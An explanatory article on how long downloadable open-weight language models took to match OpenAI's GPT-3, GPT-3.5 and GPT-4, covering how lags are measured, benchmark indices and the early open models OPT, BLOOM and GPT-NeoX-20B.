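# How long open-weight models took to match GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

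## The three OpenAI flagships and the open models that followed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Between 2020 and 2023 the American company OpenAI released three generations of these models, and others in the field measured their own models against them: GPT-3 in May 2020, the GPT-3.5 family during 2022 and early 2023, and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI let people use these flagships but not download them. Other organisations, chiefly Meta (the owner of Facebook), the research collaboration BigScience and the French company Mistral AI, built models and offered them for download. Downloadable models eventually matched each flagship. The lag is the time from a flagship's release to the release of the first downloadable model that matched it. Published figures for the same lag differ by many months.

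### How a language model is made

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the paper on BigScience's model, define language modelling as giving a probability to a whole sequence of tokens, broken into one factor per token:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. A program that can compute these factors can also generate text by repeatedly adding a likely next token.

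The model computes those probabilities from the preceding text using numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a network of 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, pretrained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of those tokens came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from a smaller set of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

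The 300 billion is the number of tokens processed, not the amount of distinct text. GPT-3's training passed over Wikipedia 3.4 times and covered less than half of the filtered crawl. The same ambiguity affects OPT, Meta's replica of GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens and a training schedule of 300 billion, so a table can correctly list either figure.

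Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested davinci, OpenAI's product name for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When they deleted the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, the share of outputs they could read as answers fell steeply on most of the datasets. The usual remedy is to put a few worked examples into the prompt, which researchers call few-shot prompting (zero-shot means no examples). On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues got 76.2% from GPT-3 with no examples and 86.4% with several. The parameters were the same both times, and the examples only made it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word.

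Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, which follows instructions. OpenAI (2022) described a two-step procedure when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on these. In the second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trainers ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI then trained a separate "reward model" on the rankings and adjusted the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

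How much ability post-training adds depends on what one tests. Ye and colleagues compared an OpenAI model trained with RLHF to its predecessor, trained without it, on nine kinds of language task. The two performed about the same on most, and the RLHF model did worse on two. But these were exercises like tagging parts of speech and classifying sentiment, which are very different from what people ask of a chatbot. A fair comparison is therefore between two base models or two chat models. That is difficult here because GPT-3 came out as a base model and the public got GPT-4 as a chat model.

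### Counting the computation

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how performance grows with size:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from simple counting. To predict the next token, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters means going backwards through the network, at about twice the cost, which adds 4 more. For GPT-3:

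6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they start from the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. They also express this total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine doing a million billion operations every second.

The estimate leaves out some of the work of "attention", the mechanism by which the network relates each token to earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the number of omitted operations per token in the forward pass as 2 × layers × context length × attention width. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a 2,048-token context and a width of 12,288, that is 4.8 billion operations, about 1.4% of the 350 billion for the parameters. Studies also differ on which parameters to count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 2020 study excluded the "embedding"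 parameters, which represent the vocabulary and word positions, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them. The difference is well under 1% for a model as big as GPT-3, but it matters more for small models.

The formula implies a trade-off between model size and the amount of training text. The compute used to train GPT-3 could instead train a model a tenth the size on ten times the text, which would mean 17.5 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Only experiments can show which model performs better, and researchers' advice on the choice changed between 2020 and 2022.

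Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula uses the number of active parameters rather than the total. The formula can't be applied to GPT-4 from published figures, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders have had to estimate them.

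### What "open-weight" covers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people outside the developer can download. Its training data and code may or may not be public, and licences vary widely.

OPT was among the most restricted releases. Zhang and colleagues released the versions up to 66 billion parameters for download but gave out the largest, OPT-175B, only on request, to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. OPT-175B is a borderline case, and would not count as open if the weights must be available to the general public. Meta also released the first LLaMA to researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM, under a Responsible AI License that forbids a list of harmful uses. Llama 2 allowed most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate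 permission, and nobody could use its outputs to improve a rival language model. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of models trained to follow instructions, still described the licensing of both Llama generations as restrictive. Mistral AI released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and resell the work.

Someone using a model through an API (application programming interface) sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, and the company decides what runs there and for how long. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI withdrew several older models, including davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so outsiders could no longer rerun comparisons with them. Even while an API model is available, outsiders cannot be certain what they are testing. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce GPT-3's published results on one reading test through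 the API, and they suspected that on another task OpenAI had added safety controls that the original model lacked.

Downloaded weights stay as they are, and their holder can examine them, run them privately and train them further. Many people did, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) names Stanford's Alpaca as the first open instruction-following model built on LLaMA. The holder still needs hardware to run the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size needs 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than one graphics processor of the time had. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) emphasized that their 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single graphics processor.

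### The releases in order

| Released | Model | Developer | Parameters | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Weights private; API |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Weights private; API |
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | 125 million to 175 billion | Research licence; largest size on request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Responsible AI License; open download |
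| November 28, 2022 | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Weights private; API |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Weights private; website |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 7 to 65 billion | Non-commercial research licence; on application |
| March 1, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Weights private; API |
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Weights private; website and API |
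| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 7 to 70 billion | Llama 2 Community License; commercial use with limits |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | About 47 billion, 13 billion active | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | Llama 3.1 Community License; commercial use with limits |

GPT-3.5 takes up four rows because it was a series of models. OpenAI released the first of them before it used the name in public. In March 2022 (March 15, according to Analytics India Magazine), OpenAI announced text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its programming model. According to Ye and colleagues, code-davinci-002 was the base model of the series. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training it further on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human graders had given full marks.

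The name GPT-3.5 became public in late November 2022. OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning, on November 28, according to Why Try AI. That same week, VentureBeat (2022) described it and ChatGPT as parts of a "GPT-3.5 series". AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, but OpenAI said ChatGPT was developed from a model that had finished training in early 2022.

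OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo on March 1, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described it as the same model used in ChatGPT and priced it at a tenth of the existing GPT-3.5 models. Ye and colleagues suspected that it was smaller than text-davinci-003, which would fit both its lower price and its weaker results on a few tasks, but OpenAI did not disclose its size. OpenAI also offered a fixed snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and said that the name gpt-3.5-turbo would refer to a newer version starting in April.

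"The release of GPT-3.5" can mean March 2022, November 2022 or March 2023. A lag counted from the first date is eleven and a half months longer than the same lag counted from the last.

### The pretraining era

The years from GPT-3 to the autumn of 2024 are often called the pretraining era, because the main way to get a better model was to pretrain a larger one or use more text. GPT-3 provided evidence for this approach. The largest comparable models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, and Brown and colleagues made GPT-3 ten times larger still. They found that the error in predicting text kept falling along nearly the same smooth curve as training compute rose, over a range a hundred times wider than earlier work had covered. A company could therefore expect a larger run to produce a better model before paying for it. Post-training made the models pleasant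 to use and took a small fraction of the computation that pretraining did.

The usual end point is September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI trained the model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and its results improved when it used more computation while answering, known as test-time compute. This gave developers a second way to raise scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) start their "reasoning era" with o1-preview. They switch to harder benchmarks from that point, arguing that the old ones could no longer test the new model's full abilities.

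The boundary is more convenient than sharp. Cloutier and colleagues call the earlier period "early scaling" and begin it in 2022, which leaves out GPT-3. They also place DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, in the earlier period, although it came out three months after o1-preview. Pretraining also continued after that release. The date still suits a study of these three flagships, since Llama 3.1 405B, the last open model in the table, came out seven weeks before o1-preview.

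## How the length of a lag is measured

Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released on July 23, 2024, was 71 days, 16 months or almost two years behind OpenAI, depending on how the lag is measured. All three figures are based on correct dates. They differ because measuring a lag requires choosing which start and end dates to use, which version of the closed model is the target, which test to use, and how close two scores must be to count as equal. People also use "lag" for two different quantities.

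### Two quantities called a lag

The time from a flagship's release until an open-weight model matches it is a forward lag.

The backward calculation starts from a new open-weight model and finds the earliest closed model that was as good. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the open-weight model's score.

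The two calculations give the same lag only when an open-weight model just reaches a closed model's level. Llama 3.1 405B surpassed the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and came close to the best closed models of mid-2024. The lag is therefore long when measured from GPT-4's release, but only a few months when measured from the release of the closed model that 405B equalled.

The figure of 71 days comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score. Raschka's text does not name the closed model behind the 71 days, but counting back from July 23 gives May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI built GPT-4o, a later model in the GPT-4 series, to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than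 smarter, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The 71 days therefore don't measure how long GPT-4 went unmatched, and they shouldn't be compared with the 16 months as evidence that the gap is shrinking.

A recent flagship that no open-weight model has matched has no forward lag yet, so an average over completed catch-ups leaves out the slowest ones. This doesn't affect GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, since open-weight models have matched all three. The backward lag can be calculated on the day an open-weight model is released, but it goes out of date. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, Raschka found it 64 days behind. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the same calculation gave 93 days.

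### Start and stop dates

Cloutier and colleagues put the end of GPT-4's training 218 days before its release, on August 8, 2022. Measuring from that date instead of the release date adds seven months to the lag. This suits a question about when OpenAI had a given capability, but it makes the comparison with Meta uneven, because the lag then includes both companies' waits before release. A like-for-like figure would run from the end of one training run to the end of the other, but outsiders seldom know both dates.

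Cloutier and colleagues cite the 218 days in response to the objection that closed developers may now spend longer on safety testing than their open-weight rivals, which would make recent catch-ups look artificially fast. They reply that such waits are not new, and that the wait was longer for GPT-4 than the roughly 114 days they estimate for Anthropic's Fable in 2026. If they are right, counting from the end of training would lengthen the old lags more than the new ones.

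Even the release date can be unclear. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper before outsiders could use the model. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks AI progress, records two dates for each model, one for the specific version and one for the model's first publication. For the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, these are November 6, 2023 and November 30, 2022. Using the wrong date would shift the start of the lag by about eleven months.

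At the other end, a developer may announce an open-weight model well before anyone can download it. The analyst firm RedMonk compared the two dates for Meta's models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese report on the findings, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Counting back 96 days from Llama 3.1's release on July 23, 2024, gives April 18, when Meta released the smaller Llama 3 models.

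It is better to measure the lag to the date a model's weights are released than to the date it is announced. Before the release, nobody outside the company can run the model or check its scores, and the company may never release the weights, as happened with Meta's Behemoth.

For 405B, the choice of dates alone gives these results:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
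| GPT-4 finishes training, August 8, 2022 | 405B weights, July 23, 2024 | 715 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 release, March 14, 2023 | 405B weights, July 23, 2024 | 497 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4 June snapshot, June 13, 2023 | 405B weights, July 23, 2024 | 406 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4 release, March 14, 2023 | 405B announcement, April 18, 2024 | 401 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o release, May 13, 2024 | 405B weights, July 23, 2024 | 71 | 2.3 |

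### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest way to determine when open-weight models caught up with a flagship is to find the first one that matched its score on a single benchmark. Epoch AI's first large study of the lag, in November 2024, used benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and also compared training compute. According to TIME, the study concluded that the best open models were about a year behind, and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

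A benchmark separates models poorly when it is too easy or too hard for them. RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when all or most models have effectively solved it, so that it no longer separates them. RedMonk still uses saturated benchmarks for historical comparisons, which is reasonable because they did separate the models of their time. When a benchmark is too hard, the scores are noisy. yaroslavvb scores every model on the same version of an index of current, hard tests, and warns that the models of 2023 score so low on it that their ranking is unreliable.

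GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, is so hard that the scores of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B show little about which model was better. In Epoch AI's tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% and Mixtral scored 29%, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.5 points, while random guessing would average 25%. A rule that treats scores as equal whenever noise could explain the difference would still count Mixtral as matching GPT-4 in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release.

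The backward calculation is just as sensitive to small differences in score. On the same test, 405B got 51%. The first closed model in Epoch AI's results to score that high was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Meta's 405B. But GPT-4o had already scored 49% and Claude 3 Opus 48%, which are practically equal to 51%. The lag becomes 71 days if GPT-4o counts as a match, and 141 days if Claude 3 Opus does.

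### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many tests reduces dependence on any single one, but models from different years have mostly been evaluated on different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, describes a method for combining different tests into one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method is a form of item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. In the standard form of the theory:

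expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A made-up example shows how this can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, and a is 1 for both. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, B's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the tests are 4 units apart. Model A took only the easy test and model C took only the hard one. Both scored 50%, which means each model's capability equals the difficulty of the test it took. C is therefore 4 units more capable than A.

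The formula also explains why tests are least informative near their limits. The score changes with capability at a rate of a × p × (1 − p), where p is the score. At 95% that rate is about a fifth of what it is at 50%, so an error of one percentage point in the score shifts the capability estimate about five times as far as it would at 50%.

The units are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and every D would not change the predicted scores, so Epoch AI has to fix two points on the scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers test, lists these points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

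Epoch AI currently fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, it rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. On a test with four options, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch also adjusts the top of the scale for benchmarks known to contain faulty questions. If a model was tested under several settings, such as different limits on thinking time, Epoch uses its best score on each benchmark. It excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores.

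Some of these details matter for the three flagships:

- The index leaves out models released before 2023, because too few scores exist for them. GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and the early GPT-3.5 models have no ECI, so the index cannot date the GPT-3 catch-up at all.
- For several older tests, including the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the school-mathematics test GSM8K, Epoch AI uses scores that developers reported themselves. Estimates for models of 2023 probably depend on these more than estimates for recent models do.
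- In the tests that Epoch AI runs itself, it uses only the chat version of each model. A match there may reflect better post-training as well as a better base model.

The measured lag also depends on which snapshot of a model is the target. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and the June 2023 version scores 121.8, so the target is about four points lower for a developer trying to match the June version. The uncertainty ranges, 121.5 to 134.0 and 119.1 to 125.7, overlap, so the true difference could be smaller.

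### A three-month average and a fourteen-month catch-up

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of about three months since January 2023. In the same analysis, an open-weight model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

To calculate the average lag, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open-weight ECI scores over time as two lines. At each score level that both lines reached, it measured how much later the open-weight line got there. The average of these delays was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because the average runs over score levels, a long delay counts only in proportion to the part of the scale it covers. Suppose open models lagged by 14 months over 3 points of the scale and by 2 months over the next 17. The average would be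 only (3 × 14 + 17 × 2) / 20 = 3.8 months. These numbers are invented, but some of the real delays after GPT-4 were short. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI also leniently counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model's score is higher by a statistically significant amount. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, released on May 7, 2024, therefore counts as matching GPT-4, with a score of 125 against 126. If a match required a score of at least 126, 405B would have qualified 77 days later with 128. The lenient rule therefore shortens the GPT-4 lag by at most two and a half months, which can't explain the difference between 14 months and three. The rule had more effect at the top of the scale, where 405B counted as equal to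 Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 128 points against 130.

In May 2026, Epoch AI switched to a backward calculation and reported an average lag of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redrew its full set of benchmark scores at random many times, allowing repeats, and re-estimated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. Poorly measured models pass this test more easily because their estimates vary more between trials. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose to six months.

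Measuring how long open-weight models took to match a particular flagship model, such as GPT-4, requires data on that model rather than any of these averages.

### Era-by-era composites

Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of benchmarks for each era. For models from 2022 to 2024, they chose the math test GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, the trivia test TriviaQA, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran most of the tests themselves. They ran open-weight models on the software and hardware in use when those models came out, and used fixed API versions of closed models.

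To combine the results, they set the best score on each test to 100, express every other score as a share of it, and take the plain average of the four:

composite = ¼ × (sum over the four tests of 100 × model's score / best score)

This is easier to follow than item response theory, but the result depends on which models are compared. For example, if only two models are compared on two tests, and model A scores 80 and 40 while model B scores 60 and 55, A's composite is 86.4 and B's is 87.5, so B leads. Adding a third model that scores 50 on the first test and 100 on the second lowers A's composite to 70 and B's to 65. A now leads, although neither model's test scores have changed.

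On this composite, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and no open-weight model in the comparison beat it until 405B, which scored 86. The lag was 510 days, or almost 17 months, counted from OpenAI's release of gpt-3.5-turbo on March 1, 2023. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, the same Meta model marks the end of the lag behind GPT-4. The choice of tests and models probably accounts for much of this, since far smaller models reached GPT-3.5 sooner on other measures.

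In the same comparison, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. That was about seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out, whereas the dates in Raschka's tracker imply that Llama 3.1 405B matched it after 71 days. Raschka uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as another item response theory estimate, based on Artificial Analysis' own evaluations. Cloutier and colleagues also count a model 1.4 points behind as a match, without a statistical test like Epoch AI's.

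### Arena votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, measures what people prefer. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model should win:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

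Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes, and a model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64%. On this measure, a lag ends when an open-weight model's rating reaches the flagship's. Tunguz, a venture investor who writes about AI, says closed models led by an enormous margin on this scale in 2023, and that open and closed models were roughly level for nearly a year after DeepSeek released R1.

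*Frontier Lag* gives a rough conversion between scales. In its sample of papers, a gap of 12 ECI points has the same percentile rank as a gap of 94.7 Arena points. By the Elo formula, the better model would win about 63% of votes at that Arena gap, so a weaker model can be many months behind and still win more than a third of the time.

Visitors to Arena write their own requests, so a model cannot memorise the answers. But voters also reward tone, length and layout, and many requests are too easy to separate strong models. Arena is useful for comparing models on everyday chat, but it is a poor guide to whether an open-weight model can match a flagship on the hardest tasks. It is no help with base models such as the original GPT-3.

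The newsletter Interconnects points out that averaging scores into a composite can hide one test on which two models are far apart. The lag can also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model of October 2026 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability, compared with an average of four months for general ability earlier that year.

### Contamination and private tests

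Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training text. The model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. This is more likely to shorten a measured lag than to lengthen it, because the follower trains later, when the questions have had more time to spread across the web. But if the flagship was trained on the questions and the follower was not, the measured lag will be too long.

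Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the benchmark, without seeing any of the actual questions. Cloutier and colleagues warn that scores on public benchmarks are especially easy to raise this way. By 2026, laboratories were buying such tasks. According to Interconnects, the leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training tasks and datasets, and the laboratories just behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount.

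Private tests, whose questions are unpublished, give some protection against inflated scores. Epoch AI notes, as one limit of its four-month estimate, that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. It suspects that open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Across 17 benchmarks in May 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

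Part of that difference may come from how people run the tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through hosting companies that promise to keep no data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Few private tests are completely private, because a closed model's developer receives the questions whenever someone sends them through its API.

These figures describe the models of 2026, and there is less evidence that they apply to the earlier catch-ups. However, WeirdML, a private benchmark that tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems, includes the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as well as later models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to reach that version's level on WeirdML, and that 405B was the model that did it. Epoch AI identified the same model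 in 2024 using public benchmarks, so on this evidence GPT-4's lag doesn't need to be lengthened to correct for contamination.

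## Matching GPT-3: OPT, BLOOM and the first LLaMA

Open-weight models matched GPT-3 sometime between May 2022 and July 2023, depending on which test results one accepts and who must be able to download the model. Epoch AI's index leaves out GPT-3, so the date has to come from tests run at the time. The developers of the open models ran many of these themselves and compared the results with scores OpenAI published in 2020. The lags below are measured from May 28, 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 paper came out.

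### EleutherAI stops at 20 billion parameters

The first attempt to match GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteer enthusiasts that formed on a chat server in July 2020. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on how the group worked, describes its initial goal as a public replication of GPT-3. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the group assembled its own collection, the Pile, from 22 sources and published it on January 1, 2021.

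The group's first models were small. It released GPT-Neo, in sizes of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on March 21, 2021, after leaving the finished models in storage for months because nobody expected much interest. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June, about a year after GPT-3. It was about a thirtieth the size of the largest GPT-3 model. EleutherAI (2021) reported that it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and as Curie, one of the smaller models that OpenAI sold through its API.

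In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply EleutherAI with enough graphics processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. The hardware was free, and in return EleutherAI promised to thank the company publicly and publish the weights. By July the group had code that could handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of graphics processors delayed delivery of the machines.

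When the cluster was ready, it was too small for the original plan. Black, Biderman and colleagues describe it in *GPT-NeoX-20B* as twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 processors each, 96 in all. Each processor achieved about 117 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 3.15 × 10²³ operations needed to train GPT-3 would have taken about 325 days without interruption. The group trained a 20-billion-parameter model instead, and on February 9, 2022, it put the weights online for anyone to download.

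EleutherAI (2022) published these accuracies, in per cent, when it announced the model:

| Test | GPT-J | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 (davinci) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven language tasks | 45.8 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), no examples | 27.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.4 |

GPT-NeoX-20B was closer to Curie than to davinci on both. The true gap was somewhat smaller, because EleutherAI later found that a bug in the code for merging the model's files had lowered some of these first scores. A later version of the paper, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), reports that five worked examples helped the model far more than they helped GPT-3 models of similar size. According to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources 20 Billion Parameter AI Language Model GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), it beat the full GPT-3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, when both had one example. Davinci led on every line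 of EleutherAI's own comparison, though the MATH result alone would date the catch-up to February 2022, after 20 months.

EleutherAI never built the larger model. Several of its leaders left for paid jobs in the months after the release, and other organisations took over the work. In February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of the year it was tied with two others for sixth place, and the largest such model was as big as GPT-3.

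### OPT-175B, a deliberate copy

Zhang and colleagues at Meta published OPT in May 2022. They set out to match the GPT-3 family in both size and performance, and largely copied its architecture and training settings. They had 992 A100 processors, ten times as many as EleutherAI.

They tested it on 16 standard tasks, using OpenAI's prompts and re-creating its procedure as well as they could. Eight of the tasks make up SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning exercises. The others include HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard ("Challenge") version. For GPT-3, they mostly used the scores that Brown and colleagues had published two years earlier.

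With no examples in the prompt, OPT's average over 14 of the 16 tasks followed GPT-3's closely at most model sizes. Zhang and colleagues left out MultiRC and WiC because each seemed to favour one of the model families disproportionately. The comparison is less clear with one or more examples in the prompt, because Zhang and colleagues describe the averages as similar in their text but write in the chart's caption that OPT lags behind GPT-3.

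The 16 tasks divide as follows:

- On ten tasks, the two were roughly level.
- OPT did worse on ARC Challenge and on MultiRC, a reading test in which a question can have several right answers. (Zhang and colleagues count three such tasks but name only these two, and the total comes to 16 only with two.)
- OPT did better on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.
- On CB, BoolQ and WSC, the scores of both families jumped about from one model size to the next. CB has only 56 test questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost two points.

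The clearest differences in that list, on WiC and MultiRC, are also the least trustworthy. GPT-3's published score on WiC was 0%, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, WiC has only two possible answers. A model that got every question wrong could get every one right by reversing its answers, so a fault in the scoring seems more likely. MultiRC is the test on which they could not reproduce GPT-3's published result through the API, so OPT's deficit there may also come from a difference in method.

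Zhang and colleagues had to run davinci through the API themselves for tests that OpenAI had not used in 2020. OPT-175B was much better at recognising hate speech. Given a few examples and asked for a yes-or-no answer, it scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, against davinci's 0.35. Zhang and colleagues suspected that safety controls in the API might have affected davinci's results, and that OPT had benefited from the large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in its training text. The same text may explain why OPT wrote toxic replies more often than davinci and showed slightly more stereotyped preferences on one of two tests of social bias.

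These results support the claim that OPT-175B was "comparable to GPT-3" on exam-like tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how well it worked in practice. Zhang and colleagues warned that OPT handled direct instructions badly, tending to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out, and that it easily got stuck repeating itself. They considered the model premature for commercial use.

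### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BigScience wanted to build a large multilingual model that outsiders could study, not to copy GPT-3. It trained BLOOM on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 30% of that text was English, so BLOOM was trained on well under half as much English as GPT-3, though the two models had almost the same number of parameters.

BLOOM's English results were nevertheless respectable. Le Scao and colleagues compared it with OPT-175B on SuperGLUE, with one worked example in each prompt. BLOOM scored higher on four tasks and about the same on the rest, though neither model did much better than guessing on many of the tasks. BLOOM, released in July 2022, was also the first model of GPT-3's size that the public could download without asking permission.

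A third candidate, GLM-130B, came from China in August 2022. Tsinghua University developed the 130-billion-parameter model for English and Chinese, with computing power from the start-up Zhipu AI. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on predicting the last word of a passage, and about nine on a selection of BIG-bench tasks. Developers tend to highlight tests their model does well on, so these three results are weak evidence that GLM-130B was better overall. The announcement described the weights as publicly available, but in October users still had to fill in an application form to get them.

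### HELM, the independent test

By the autumn of 2022 there were three open models of roughly GPT-3's size, each released with results on its own choice of tests. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a Stanford University project that published its results that November. The average model previously had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests, and the project raised that to 96%.

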